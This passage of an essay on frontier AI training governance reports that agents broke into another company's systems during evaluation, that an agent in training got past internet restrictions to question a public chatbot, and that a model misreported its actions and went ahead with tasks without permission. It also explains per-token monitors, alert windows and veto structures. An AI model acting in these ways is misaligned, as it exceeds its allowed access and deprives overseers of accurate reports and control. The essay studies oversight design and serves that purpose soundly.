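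The events of 2026 showed that a model could do harm before anyone proposed to release it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI also had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI told reporters that the 2023 framework was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

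OpenAI then set rules for stopping individual runs. Classifiers examined the model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to show that it was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An agent might therefore continue for an hour after the first suspicion. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

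In September an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to apply more reinforcement learning to the same base model, so it evidently thought better fine-tuning might fix the problem.

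These faults also matter for the 2022 plan, because a person reviewing automated research needs an accurate account of which experiments the system ran, including the ones that failed. If the system misreports its actions, the reviewer has to repeat more of the research to check it.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of those industries.

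*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The training team writes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which includes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Finally, the case goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A senior leader is accountable for the case, and this counts in that person's performance review.

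Under the guidelines, the system also pauses a run automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. This could have stopped the 2019 run with the reversed reward while the researchers slept, if a monitor had noticed the problem. Those researchers had wanted any labeller to be able to stop training, but in 2026 senior managers held the formal vetoes.

The value of three vetoes depends on how independently the reviewers judge. Suppose a run is dangerous and each reviewer has an even chance of realising it. If they judge independently, all three miss the danger one time in eight. If they read the same evidence, feel the same pressure to continue and always reach the same conclusion, they miss it half the time, just as a single reviewer would. The written dissent should help with shared evidence, but it does less about shared pressure, especially as OpenAI's safety teams now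 report to a vice-president who is also responsible for research.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised the proposal but wanted to extend the vetoes to more people, ideally including the board and ordinary technical staff. He also thought that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if the company blocked it or the model gave up, because otherwise good containment could hide evidence of bad alignment. He doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

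The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI addressed part of this gap in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The internal advisory group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

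Board oversight depends on who is on the committee and how much they know. OpenAI created the committee in 2024 with several board members and five senior staff, including Madry and Schulman. By 2025 only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Under the new guidelines, the committee and auditors should be able to see the safety cases. This gives them a better basis for objecting, but executives still hold the named vetoes over training runs.

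A company that stops also falls behind its competitors. OpenAI cited this disadvantage when it called for shared limits on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. At the first level, developers would have to show that they could monitor a model reliably.

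OpenAI suggested setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The measure suits pretraining, but fine-tuning can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI published for its own models, and the company didn't say who would enforce the limits.

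Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The company's own leaders chose the delay, as OpenAI's leaders did with its pauses. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down had already passed, but that it would be hard for one company to do so alone. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people would be enough.

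### Embedded and separate teams

Safety researchers who work with a product team can see the real rewards, logs and failures, and can change the next run. The missing test for sycophancy showed how large this advantage is. The case for embedding researchers in product teams is strong for problems that already appear in products or that they can study in real training tasks.

The case for leaving research to product teams is weaker for problems that will appear only in much more capable systems. A product team will almost always have something more urgent to do than work on obfuscated arguments, which today's models can't sustain long enough to cause trouble. Superalignment was supposed to protect this kind of research. Its failure is better evidence against giving a separate team a budget that executives can withhold than against having separate teams. Google DeepMind has a research team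 beside a Gemini team, which avoids some of the isolation, but the research still depends on one company's priorities.

Independence matters most when someone has to veto work. A researcher can learn a great deal from working beside the people who train a model, but still find it hard to stop a run those colleagues have spent months preparing. Glaese's combined role gives her the authority to fix a safety problem early, but also makes her answerable for the research that a veto would delay. OpenAI could keep its researchers embedded and give a veto to someone outside that chain of command, such as a member of the board committee who has their own technical staff and access to the logs. An outside evaluator could also hold the veto, but only if the company agreed in advance to stop when told to.
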